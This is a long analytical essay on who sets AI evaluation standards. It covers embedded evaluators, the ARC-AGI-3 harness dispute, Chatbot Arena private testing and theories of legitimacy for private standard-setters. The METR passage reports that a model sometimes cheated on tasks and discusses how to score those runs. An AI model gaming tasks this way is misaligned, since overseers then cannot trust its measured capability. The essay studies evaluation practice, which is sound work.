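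Goodfire is the oddest of the four. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, but it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for over $5 billion. AEF-1's rule covers only control by the developer whose model is being tested, so Anthropic's stake wouldn't break the rule, though Goodfire would have to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The letter's ban covers ownership by any frontier company, but the letter doesn't make clear whether a minority investment counts.

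### Compliance or coincidence?

A developer can do what a standard requires without being influenced by it. The letter deserves credit for a change only if a developer made that change after the letter appeared and at least partly because of it.

The letter doesn't explain Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture. Amodei made his pledge six days before the letter, and the two companies must have negotiated before either document came out. Developers' pledges probably influenced the letter, since it opens by welcoming their calls for embedded evaluators. The pledges gave the signatories specific commitments to address.

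OpenAI's agreements came after the letter, but OpenAI linked them to the White House accord, in which it had agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls. Apollo's right to explain redactions, which METR and Redwood lacked in the summer, is a step toward the letter's goals. But METR and Redwood had already said they expected more transparency in future evaluations, so OpenAI may simply have been moving beyond the cautious terms of a pilot.

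AEF-1 may have had more influence than the letter, through the evaluators. Apollo's rule on unfavourable findings closely resembles the one SecureBio follows, and both METR and Transluce had used AEF-1 before OpenAI signed agreements with them. An evaluator that has publicly adopted a standard can tell a developer that complying requires certain terms. If the developer signs a contract containing those terms, it has accepted part of the standard and made it enforceable, even if the contract never mentions AEF-1. The contracts aren't public, so this is a plausible guess.

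No developer seems to have answered the letter directly. The closest thing to a reply is that Anthropic and OpenAI have both said no standards for embedded evaluation exist. Anthropic said this the day the letter came out, referring to standards for what evaluators should see and how they should report. OpenAI said it to NPR two months later, and NPR didn't present it as a response to the letter.

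The claim is partly right. The signatories wrote that conditions like theirs "should be increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", which suggests that they didn't regard the letter as a finished standard. Neither document settles practical matters such as who may read internal messages. But the letter cites AEF-1 as an example of the kind of terms the signatories had in mind, and AEF-1's rules on control, conflicts of interest and editorial autonomy make as much sense for an evaluator working inside a developer as for one outside it, so a developer could have used them as a starting point.

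The evaluators' behaviour may have weakened the letter more than the developers' silence did. The signatories included Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, and Charles Foster, who works on policy at METR. Two months later, both organisations agreed to carry out assessments at OpenAI on terms that critics consider well below the letter's minimum. Everyone had signed in a personal capacity, so neither organisation broke a promise, and an evaluator can reasonably prefer partial access to none. Still, OpenAI could see that experienced evaluators would do the work without employee-level access, so it had less reason to offer more.

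## Who decides what counts as a benchmark result

An organisation that runs a benchmark can keep some of the questions secret, so that nobody else can produce an official score, and can decide which tools and settings a model may use. Embedded evaluators lack this control. Developers want good scores for their launch announcements, so they have a reason to accept these conditions even when they dislike them. Outside bodies probably come closer to making binding rules with benchmarks than anywhere else in AI evaluation.

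### How a test becomes the standard

Usually nobody decides that a benchmark should become a standard. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critical studies and concluded that citation is a major reason benchmarks become standards. A research team picks a test, perhaps for convenience, and publishes a score along with its new model. If the model becomes popular, other teams run the same test to compare their own models with it. Reviewers come to expect the score, even from researchers whose work would suit a more specific test better.

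ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, became a standard largely through an annual contest that researchers held from 2010. In 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto won with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. After that, computer vision researchers who wanted attention had a strong incentive to report ImageNet scores. The dataset's popularity made it the common yardstick, even though it was not a fair sample of the world's pictures. Eriksson and colleagues describe the contest's success as unforeseen and note that the dataset has since become a symbol of bias.

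One study in the review looked at 3,765 benchmarks and found that only a small minority were widely adopted. New benchmarks have trouble gaining an audience because well-cited ones already have it. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, warn regulators against using citation counts to choose which benchmarks to trust.

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, are more worried about who benefits. They argue that popular benchmarks direct the work of thousands of researchers towards goals those researchers didn't choose, while the companies with the most computing power collect most of the rewards. Most popular language benchmarks test only English, for example, so a team that improves a model's grasp of a less common language gets little recognition. Branford and Kraft call this system an "avoidable" injustice because the big companies could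 change it, though they don't accuse those companies of designing it.

One of their examples shows how fragile such a standard can be. Many researchers measure hateful language with RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that relies on an automated scoring service called Perspective API. The service's scores became the accepted measure of toxicity despite its known biases. It is now about to close, and because somebody else owns it, researchers can't keep the benchmark running, even though it has thousands of citations.

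The argument about power is convincing for tests that developers created or paid for. It is less convincing when a small outside body writes the rules and large developers do badly under them, as happened with ARC-AGI-3.

### ARC Prize's rules, and OpenAI's objection

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of unfamiliar turn-based games for the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. A model gets no instructions and must work out the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

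The score depends on efficiency as well as success. At launch, ARC Prize divided the number of actions a human needed by the number the model needed, and squared the result. A model that took 100 actions where a human took 10 would get (10/100)² = 1% for that level. Without the square it would get 10%. The square penalises models that try everything until something works. ARC Prize could choose to use it without asking any developer.

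ARC Prize also decided what software could surround the model. It excluded custom harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not the ingenuity of the people who built tools for it. A test with Duke University supported this exclusion. With a hand-crafted harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

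In July, Anthropic's Opus 5 took the record with 30.2%, far above the 7.8% of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI blamed the harness, the official software used to run the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the transcript passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

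The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, is based on two scores measured under different conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on hidden games with ARC Prize's settings, so the scores don't show which model is better.

Still, OpenAI had a point, because a person playing the games remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that harnesses built for the benchmark were not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair. He admitted that using different settings for different companies could create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

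### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model keep notes. The Provider Adapter harness adds the company's own methods for managing memory, which for Astra were the two settings from July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs on the hidden games for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four.

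| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points above its best Standard result. The adapter runs also cost less, probably because the model didn't have to work out the same information repeatedly.

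ARC Prize could decide which score was comparable with other companies' results because it runs the leaderboard. The leaderboard uses scores from the Standard harness for comparison, and this works as long as people accept them. OpenAI considered another harness more realistic, but that didn't change which score counted. Even on the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, up from Sol's 7.8%.

ARC Prize couldn't settle which score OpenAI would advertise. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The score is accurate, since ARC Prize ran that test itself. It may even be the more useful score for customers, who will normally use Astra with its memory features on. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage without those features, but a company that wants software to fill in forms needn't care whether Astra can.

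OpenAI's comparison with other models is much harder to defend. Its results table lists Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2%. A footnote discloses that Astra ran with two changed settings, but it doesn't mention that the other two models ran without them. OpenAI knew how much these settings mattered, because five weeks earlier it had shown that they roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games. A better harness can help other models too. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with one built by Nvidia.

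Readers got different versions of the result. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) led with ARC Prize's comparable figure on launch day. The blogger Simon Willison led with 99.9% but explained the harness and gave the lower score. But The Next Web reported that the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely, and that its own launch coverage had repeated it without the caveat.

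ARC Prize's rules gave it little basis to object. Its testing policy lets it remove manipulated results and bar offenders from future tests, and it reserves its "Verified" badge for scores that have passed its process. But OpenAI was quoting a score that ARC Prize had published, and the policy has no rule on which of two such scores a developer must show. ARC Prize could allow the badge only where both scores appear together. That would help if developers cared about the badge, but a company can launch a model without one.

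ARC Prize also weakened its own message a little. Its president, Greg Kamradt, supplied a quotation for OpenAI's announcement describing Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He based this on the Provider Adapter runs, in which Astra used fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels, but the quotation doesn't mention the harness. ARC Prize was more careful on its own website, where it said that it was not claiming Astra was an artificial general intelligence, and that the benchmark doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

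OpenAI's table could be checked against an outside figure, but most of the time a reader who doubts a developer's number has nothing to compare it with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

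Developers can also revise their own tables. The Next Web reports that *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Some changes favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. Vincent Sunn Chen, of the AI data company Snorkel AI, suggested a rule that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. No outside body currently has enough control over developers' websites to enforce such a rule.

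### Does cheating count?

An outside body that controls its whole test may still have to choose between several defensible results. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half of the time. Sol sometimes cheated, and METR reported three figures:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure,
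- about 71 hours if METR discards the runs in which the model cheated,
- over 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in each case. To see how this can happen, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person 12 hours. It solves 45 honestly, fails 25 and cheats on 30. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 45%, so its time horizon is less than 12 hours. If the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 45 out of 70, or 64%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 75%. Under the last two rules, the horizon is longer than 12 hours. It could be much longer, because a model's success rate may fall only slowly as tasks get longer.

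The best way to score runs in which a model cheated depends on what the reader wants to know. An employer who needs working software should count them as failures. Discarding them is neutral only if the model would have solved those tasks about as often as the others, which is unlikely if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes is a poor measure of useful work, though someone worried about a model that gets around restrictions might want to know how often it managed to.

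METR called none of the three figures robust. It was right to publish all of them, because a single number would have hidden how much the result depended on the rule. But this also let people choose which figure to put in a headline. An enthusiast could truthfully quote 270 hours and a sceptic 11, just as OpenAI could truthfully quote 99.9%.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. This seems to give developers much less influence, though LMArena, the organisation behind it, controls which models take part and how often they appear.

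*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies had been able to test many private versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers found 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with published weights had received 29.7% between them. Training a model on more of this data raised its win rate on a related automated test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the same leaderboard.

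A company can raise its score without improving its model by testing many versions and picking the one that scores highest. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and the random error in each one's measured rating has a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 20 points above that version's true level, an advantage that a company testing only one version doesn't get.

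LMArena disputed many of the paper's figures. It replied that every company could submit more models, so a company that chose to submit fewer wasn't treated unfairly, and that it published scores only for models the public could use. If the versions really differ in quality, the winner also scores higher partly because it is a better model, and it deserves a better score. This is a fair answer to part of the complaint. An organisation can remove most of the luck by scoring the released version on fresh votes alone, but that wouldn't remove the advantage of a company that can make 27 attempts to learn what voters like.

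The Llama 4 launch had already shown another weakness. Meta advertised second place on the leaderboard, which it had won with an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its policy the way LMArena expected, and updated its rules. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has since said in an interview quoted by Branford and Kraft that the Llama 4 benchmark "results were fudged a little bit".

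After *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, LMArena agreed to change how it chose which models to show voters, which could make the distribution of data fairer. It did not agree to publish the scores of private versions, saying that outsiders could not test them. Outside criticism therefore changed one rule, but not the one that had attracted the most attention, and LMArena made both decisions.

### What the organisers need from developers

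LMArena needs companies to keep submitting models, because few people would visit a leaderboard that lacked the best ones. Private testing gives companies a reason to take part, so strictly limiting it might drive some of them away. But the current arrangement makes the ranking harder to trust.

ARC Prize depends on developers in other ways. It accepts donations from AI companies, including free use of their models. It has to send its hidden games to the companies' servers, so it requires them to agree not to keep the data, and it admits that some might leak over time. OpenAI must also have given it early access to Astra, since the results came out on launch day. The two were already working together in December 2024, when ARC Prize presented the results of OpenAI's o3 model at an OpenAI event alongside chief executive Sam Altman. ARC Prize wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*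 (2024) that it looked forward to working with OpenAI on future benchmarks.

ARC Prize has sensible protections against undue influence. It discloses its donors, and staff with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. Sponsors can't delay results. Three academics review its methods, though not each score. ARC Prize published the comparable figure for Astra, 62.7%, on the day OpenAI would most have wanted people to see 99.9%, which is some evidence that these protections work.

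ARC Prize has applied its spending limit less firmly. The testing policy caps each evaluation on the hidden games at $10,000. All twelve of Astra's published runs cost more than that at retail prices, and the most expensive cost nearly five times as much. There may be an innocent explanation, such as donated credits, and few readers would have wanted ARC Prize to leave out the most talked-about model of the year. But a smaller company could reasonably object if ARC Prize applied the limit to its $11,000 evaluation.

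ARC Prize can define a comparable score without OpenAI's agreement because it owns the benchmark's name, holds the hidden games and runs the tests itself. If OpenAI withdrew its early access, ARC Prize could still test the public version of the model and publish a few weeks later, at greater expense. If OpenAI refused to promise not to keep the games, ARC Prize would have to choose between exposing them and leaving the model off the leaderboard. It would still control what an official score meant, but might not have one for the model most people wanted to know about.

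## What makes a private standard-setter legitimate

ARC Prize can define an official score because it owns the benchmark, and medical journal editors could require researchers to register clinical trials because they controlled what the journals published. That control didn't give either group a right to set rules for other people, just as the gunman in H.L.A. Hart's example has no right to the money he forces his victim to hand over.

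*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. A careless rating firm could gain sociological legitimacy through good publicity without having the right to rule, and a scrupulous group of evaluators could have that right even if nobody has heard of it.

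If a standard-setter has the right to rule, a developer has what Buchanan and Keohane call a content-independent reason to comply, one that doesn't depend on the merits of the particular rule. In their example, a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has a reason to follow even a rule she thinks useless. Suppose Corvane, the invented developer, is convinced that 18 days of testing would reveal as much as 20. On the evidence view, Corvane has hardly any reason to allow the last two days, but if a legitimate body chose 20, Corvane has some reason to allow them anyway.

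Legitimacy matters most when people agree that they need a rule but disagree about which one. Few drivers question the highway authority's right to choose which side of the road they use, because they don't mind which side it is. Evaluators and developers do care whether a test lasts 10 days or 20, so they may question a standard-setter's right to decide.

### A standard by twelve evaluators

A single invented case makes the main theories of legitimacy easier to compare. Twelve evaluation organisations, including Lowfield, write a standard for testing frontier models. It requires 20 business days of access to the model, disclosure of who paid for the test, and a report from which the developer can remove only hazardous or confidential details.

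The twelve publish a draft, take public comments for 60 days and answer each comment in writing. Corvane objects that minor updates don't need 20 days, so the drafters exempt those updates. They refuse Corvane's request for the right to block publication. The twelve then vote to adopt the standard. Developers have no vote, and all the frontier developers reject the final text.

### What different audiences believe

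Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, describes three forms of sociological legitimacy. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy if it serves its audience's interests, moral legitimacy if the audience thinks it does the right thing, and cognitive legitimacy if the audience understands it easily or takes it for granted. Reinecke, van Bommel and Spicer explain that cognitive legitimacy rests on subconscious assumptions that people use to place an organisation in a familiar category.

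An insurer that saves money by reading thorough test reports would give the twelve evaluators pragmatic legitimacy. A journalist who thinks testers ought to be free to publish bad news would give them moral legitimacy. Cognitive legitimacy would probably take years, because people would have to come to take the standard for granted. Few people who buy a lamp with a UL mark ask who wrote the safety rules, but people would ask who wrote a new standard for AI tests.

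On this account, a standard-setter can be legitimate without any developer's consent. The twelve can be legitimate among insurers and journalists even if Corvane regards their standard as an expensive nuisance. But Suchman's categories describe what an audience believes, so they can't show whether Corvane or the insurers are right about the standard.

Some theories give the regulated companies a bigger role in making a standard-setter legitimate. *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?* (Bernstein and Cashore, 2007) examines "non-state market driven" schemes, such as forest certification, which encourage compliance by tracking responsibly produced goods along the supply chain. These schemes get their authority from market audiences rather than governments. *Hard Choices, Soft Law* lists the main audiences in forestry as landowners, forest managers, producers and the companies that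 buy from them. Most of these are businesses that the rules would constrain.

If the same is true of AI, the twelve evaluators don't yet have much authority, because an important part of their audience has rejected them. Pressure from customers might make developers comply without creating that authority. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, defines political legitimacy as a community's acceptance and justification of shared rule, and argues that there is no real authority if members decide case by case whether to support it. A developer that allows 20 days for one launch because a large bank insisted, and 10 for the next because nobody did, is responding to the bank and hasn't accepted the standard. On Bernstein's account, developers must eventually accept the standard as a rule for it to have authority, but they don't need a vote on the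 draft.

Audiences also change their minds about what a private body must do to earn acceptance. Bernstein (2011) noted that private environmental and social schemes faced far stricter demands for democracy and deliberation than state-led schemes. Dingwerth (2017), in *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative*, asked why private sustainability regulators had come to rely less on democratic claims. A public comment period might therefore do less to earn acceptance in one decade than it did in the decade before.

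Different audiences may also want incompatible things from a standard-setter. Black's *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* examines regulation in which the state is not the only authority. Private regulators in these regimes often can't rely on state institutions, so they need to motivate the people whose behaviour they want to change. They face many legitimacy claims, often conflicting, and satisfying one audience may change the organisation in ways that affect its standing with others.

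The twelve would soon have this problem. Academic researchers want full publication, biosecurity officials want some methods kept secret, and Corvane wants confidentiality. If the twelve publish every comment they receive, researchers will be pleased, but Corvane may stop explaining why a particular kind of access is dangerous. Black deliberately offers no test of when a regulator is legitimate, so her account doesn't settle whether developers must consent. But it suggests that the twelve will be tempted to give up their publication rule to win developers' support, and that researchers would trust them less if they did.

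### Participation, procedure and results

Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who writes mainly about the European Union, distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the participation of the people a decision governs, and output legitimacy comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on qualities of the process in between, such as whether it is open, accountable and competent. She doubts that a good process can make up for poor participation or poor results, although a corrupt or secretive one can undermine both input and output legitimacy.

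The twelve do well on throughput because they answered every comment and changed the draft when Corvane's objections were valid. How well they do on output won't be known until evaluators have used the standard and somebody has checked whether it finds problems that shorter tests miss.

Their input legitimacy is weak, whether it depends on the developers the standard governs or the public it protects. Developers were heard but had no vote. The public had no vote either, and probably few of its members sent comments. Giving developers three seats would still leave the public without a vote. Even with those seats, Scharpf's account wouldn't require each developer to agree, because citizens who lose a fair vote can still be bound by the result.

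Giving less powerful parties a hearing can sometimes win their support. Bernstein reports that Ian Hurd studied the founding of the United Nations Security Council in 1945 and compared outcomes, procedures and fairness as sources of its legitimacy. Hurd found that deliberative procedures mattered most, especially to small states, though he had trouble separating the three in practice. The comparison with AI is imperfect because frontier developers are more like the great powers of 1945 than the small states.

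### Raz's service conception

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that a person would better act on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by weighing those reasons herself. Once she accepts a justified directive, she should let it replace her own weighing of the reasons it covers. Otherwise she would reintroduce the mistakes the authority was supposed to prevent.

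Corvane already has a reason not to release a dangerous model after inadequate testing. Suppose it plans ten launches and has to decide how long to test each model. Using its own judgment, it tests four models too briefly because each deadline seems urgent. The 20-day rule would be wrong only once, when ten days would have been enough. Unless that unnecessary delay does more harm than all four hurried tests, Corvane does better by following the rule every time, even when the rule is wrong.

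Raz doesn't think authority requires consent, and Corvane's rejection of the standard could be another misjudgement. But on Raz's theory, authority varies by subject and by developer, so a standard can be legitimate in some clauses and only advisory in others. The twelve may have authority over Corvane on conflicts of interest, where a developer is a poor judge of its own case, but none on how to get the best performance from Corvane's model, which its engineers understand better. They may have more authority over a small developer that has never run a serious test.

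The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's account confuses good advice with a right to give orders. A woman might be richer if she followed all her clever neighbour's investment advice, but she wouldn't wrong him by ignoring it. The objection has some force here, because the twelve's expertise gives Corvane a reason to follow their rule but doesn't show that Corvane would wrong them by breaking it. Corvane might wrong the people whom a hurried test put at risk.

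### Buchanan and Keohane's criteria

Buchanan and Keohane designed their criteria for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which govern people who do not share a democracy. Keohane later adapted them to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics. The criteria need some adjustment for a private group, but they are more specific than the other theories.

- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights. The twelve pass easily.
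- **Comparative benefit:** the institution must provide something people couldn't otherwise get. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better without high costs of switching. The twelve have a good claim if the only other choice is each developer's own rules, and a weaker one if a competent public agency is ready to take over.
- **Institutional integrity:** the institution's conduct must not differ grossly from its stated procedures and goals. One of Buchanan and Keohane's examples is research by Randall Stone, who found that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. The twelve would have a similar problem if Lowfield accepted ten days from its biggest client and still called the test compliant.

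Each of these criteria counts towards legitimacy, but a body can fall short on one and still have a fair claim to it. Outsiders also need enough information to judge whether a body meets the criteria, and a chance to challenge whom it answers to and what it is for. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank was highly accountable, but to its largest donors. Evaluators who depend on developers' fees could likewise be accountable to the wrong people.

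Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. They reject a requirement that every state consent, because it would give tyrannies a "legitimacy veto". The consent of democratic states matters because their people have a right to govern themselves. Corvane has shareholders and customers but doesn't represent a self-governing people, so the presumption doesn't apply to it. Opposition from all the democratic governments concerned would be a more serious objection to the twelve's standard than Corvane's lack of consent.

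A developer's signature wouldn't be strong evidence of legitimacy either. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a weak state's consent to join the World Trade Organization is hardly voluntary, because staying out would harm it so much. If Corvane signed only because half its customers threatened to leave, its signature would reflect those customers' power, so it would be poor evidence of the twelve's right to rule.

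### Where the verdicts differ

| Account | Must developers consent? | Verdict on the twelve evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Suchman's three forms | No | Legitimate among audiences that approve |
| Market audiences | Eventually, as an important audience | Not yet legitimate |
| Black's conflicting audiences | No fixed rule | No verdict; expect pressure to compromise |
| Participation | Not individually, but they need a voice | Weak, for the public as well as developers |
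| Procedure | No, but they need a hearing | Fairly strong |
| Results | No | Unknown until people use the standard |
| Raz | No | Stronger on conflicts of interest than on technical methods |
| Buchanan and Keohane | No | Promising, if members keep their own rules |

Small changes to the case would affect the standard's legitimacy on some accounts but not others. If developers had held three of fifteen votes and lost, the standard would do better on participation, but on Raz's account their involvement would matter only if it had improved the rules. If all the developers came to treat the standard as a normal part of a launch, it would be legitimate on the market account, even if it turned out to detect nothing that shorter tests miss. Detecting nothing more than those tests would badly damage its claim to legitimacy on the basis of results, Raz's account and comparative benefit.

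### "The standards metaphor"

Formal standards organisations have spent more than a century building procedures to make their rules acceptable. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (*Yale Journal of Law & Technology*) that AI evaluations benefit from the prestige of those procedures without going through them. They use "standard" to mean roughly what ISO publishes, an agreed way to carry out a technical process, written by experts and usually approved by a recognised body. They describe how companies and officials talk about evaluations as if they were standards in this sense, and call this habit the "standards metaphor".

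AI evaluations probably do not work as standards do, mainly because the order is reversed. In other industries, people agree on a requirement and then test whether a product meets it, whereas in AI somebody publishes a test and it takes the place of the missing agreement. A company could release a benchmark for "fairness" before anyone had settled what fairness requires of a chatbot, and a high score would look like compliance with a requirement that nobody had agreed on. A company can also pick the benchmarks on which its model scores well, because new ones appear constantly and nobody agrees on which to use.

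AI evaluations also differ from formal standards in how they are made. ISO has voting rules, requirements for balanced representation and ways of handling opposing views, and the Internet Engineering Task Force looks for "rough consensus". Evaluations are mostly released ad hoc, and Abdu and Jacobs say this is often done with little attention to conflicts of interest. The people who write evaluations are usually experts in AI, even when the subject is child safety or elections. A company that publishes a test of election misinformation may appear to be an authority on elections.

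Abdu and Jacobs are less convincing when they read testimony by Anthropic's Dario Amodei as an argument for delaying regulation and putting industry expertise at the centre. Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that testing was much less developed for AI than for aeroplanes and cars, and asked for money for research on measurement. He said the research was needed so that "a testing and auditing regime is actually effective", which a supporter of regulation might also say.

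They acknowledge that formal standards can also serve narrow interests. Since about the 1980s, small groups of companies have written many standards quickly by leaving other interests out, and large firms sometimes push for complicated rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. They also doubt that making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem, because it would give evaluations more prestige while hiding the political choices in them, such as whose safety counts and which languages a model must handle well.

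Still, they would take several practices from standard-setting. Agreement on a standard should come before the evaluation. Drafters should define a concept such as "harm" carefully and test the definition, with help from experts in that harm and people who would suffer it. Deliberation should continue after a system is in use, to check whether the standard still serves its purpose. They want policymakers to ensure that somebody represents the public interest throughout.

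Solow-Niederman's *Can AI Standards Have Politics?* uses examples from the European Union, China and the United States to argue that standards are never neutral, and that admitting this may make them less useful as voluntary rules. If the twelve admit that 20 days reflects a judgement about how much risk the public should bear, Corvane can reply that it has judged differently.

### A defence of evaluation standards

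*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), by Weidinger, Raji, Wallach and colleagues, agrees with much of this account of the problems but is more hopeful about solving them. It draws on the history of transport, aerospace and pharmaceutical engineering to argue that metrics should apply to real-world performance and be refined repeatedly, and that the field should establish institutions and norms for evaluation. Mueller and Yoo (2025) are also fairly optimistic about private standards in general and call the challenges "surmountable".

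A defender could use the lesson about refinement to question the order that Abdu and Jacobs recommend. People often can't write a good rule about testing until they have run some bad tests. Engineers examined where models failed and found that SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions. A committee that met before anyone had used the benchmark might not have thought to forbid tests that require an unstated function name. On technical questions like this, evaluations and standards probably have to develop together.

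The recommended order makes more sense for questions of value. Better evidence about a model can't settle how much risk its users should have to accept. If developers publish a test with a pass mark first, they decide this without consulting anyone.

The defender can also point out that the twelve evaluators' document states how long a test should last and what a report should disclose, rather than setting a benchmark. It also went through a draft, a comment period and a vote. This makes it much closer to the standard that Abdu and Jacobs find missing than to the tests they criticise. Their argument is strongest against a developer that offers its own benchmark scores as proof of safety. They could still object that all twelve drafters are AI evaluators, and that nobody who defends hospital computers or counts votes helped write the text. The twelve could partly meet that objection by recruiting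 such people as drafters.

### Is it unfair to leave developers out?

Developers could complain that other people are making rules that burden them. They might appeal to the all-affected principle, roughly that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* treats this as a principle of political inclusion. A 20-day delay would affect Corvane, and perhaps its staff and investors.

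But the principle gives a say to everyone affected, including the patients of a hospital that someone might attack with Corvane's model. It doesn't give one party a veto, just as a defendant's right to a hearing doesn't include a seat on the jury. Corvane had a hearing, and the standard changed as a result. Its complaint would be much stronger if the twelve had ignored its point about minor updates.

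A veto would also let those a rule is meant to restrain decide whether it is legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane observe that an institution created to prevent unjust wars would hardly lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging one opposed it. Developers aren't waging war, and some of their objections, such as those about the theft of unreleased models, may be correct. The twelve should judge whether each objection is correct, without giving it extra weight for coming from a company they want to test.

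Blocking outside rules can also leave companies to write their own. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes this happening with AI hiring tools in the United States. Federal guidelines from 1978 set technical requirements for hiring tests, but they don't fit AI systems well, and neither Congress nor the responsible agency has written new ones. In practice, the internal documents of the companies that run the tools are coming to define what the law requires.

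Financial auditing offers a precedent for standards that the companies being assessed can't veto. For decades an institute of American accountants wrote the standards for auditing companies. The companies could comment on drafts, as Corvane did, but couldn't block the standards. Few people think this is unfair, because investors would have little use for an audit on terms that the company had chosen.

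The precedent supports only part of what the twelve want. Auditing standards mainly tell auditors how to work and when they may approve a company's accounts. If a company withholds its records, the auditor can refuse to approve its accounts, which hurts the company because the law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts. By analogy, the twelve don't need Corvane's permission to decide what Lowfield must disclose or when it may call a test adequate. To claim that Corvane must hand over its model for 20 days, they would need either a law or a further argument, such as Raz's.

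American auditing also shows that people can distrust auditors as much as the companies they audit. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress transferred the power to set standards for audits of listed companies to a new board. Certified accountants could hold only two of its five seats. The twelve evaluators also have a financial interest in their 20-day rule, because they sell the tests it would lengthen.

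## Who should set evaluation standards

AI evaluation does not yet have an equivalent of the American audit board. At least six kinds of body could write evaluation standards, but each has a serious weakness.

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Representation | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Know their own models best | Weakest, since they would set their own exam | Mainly shareholders and customers | Fast |
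| Evaluators | Have tested several developers' models | Need developers' goodwill to get access | Mostly AI specialists | Fast |
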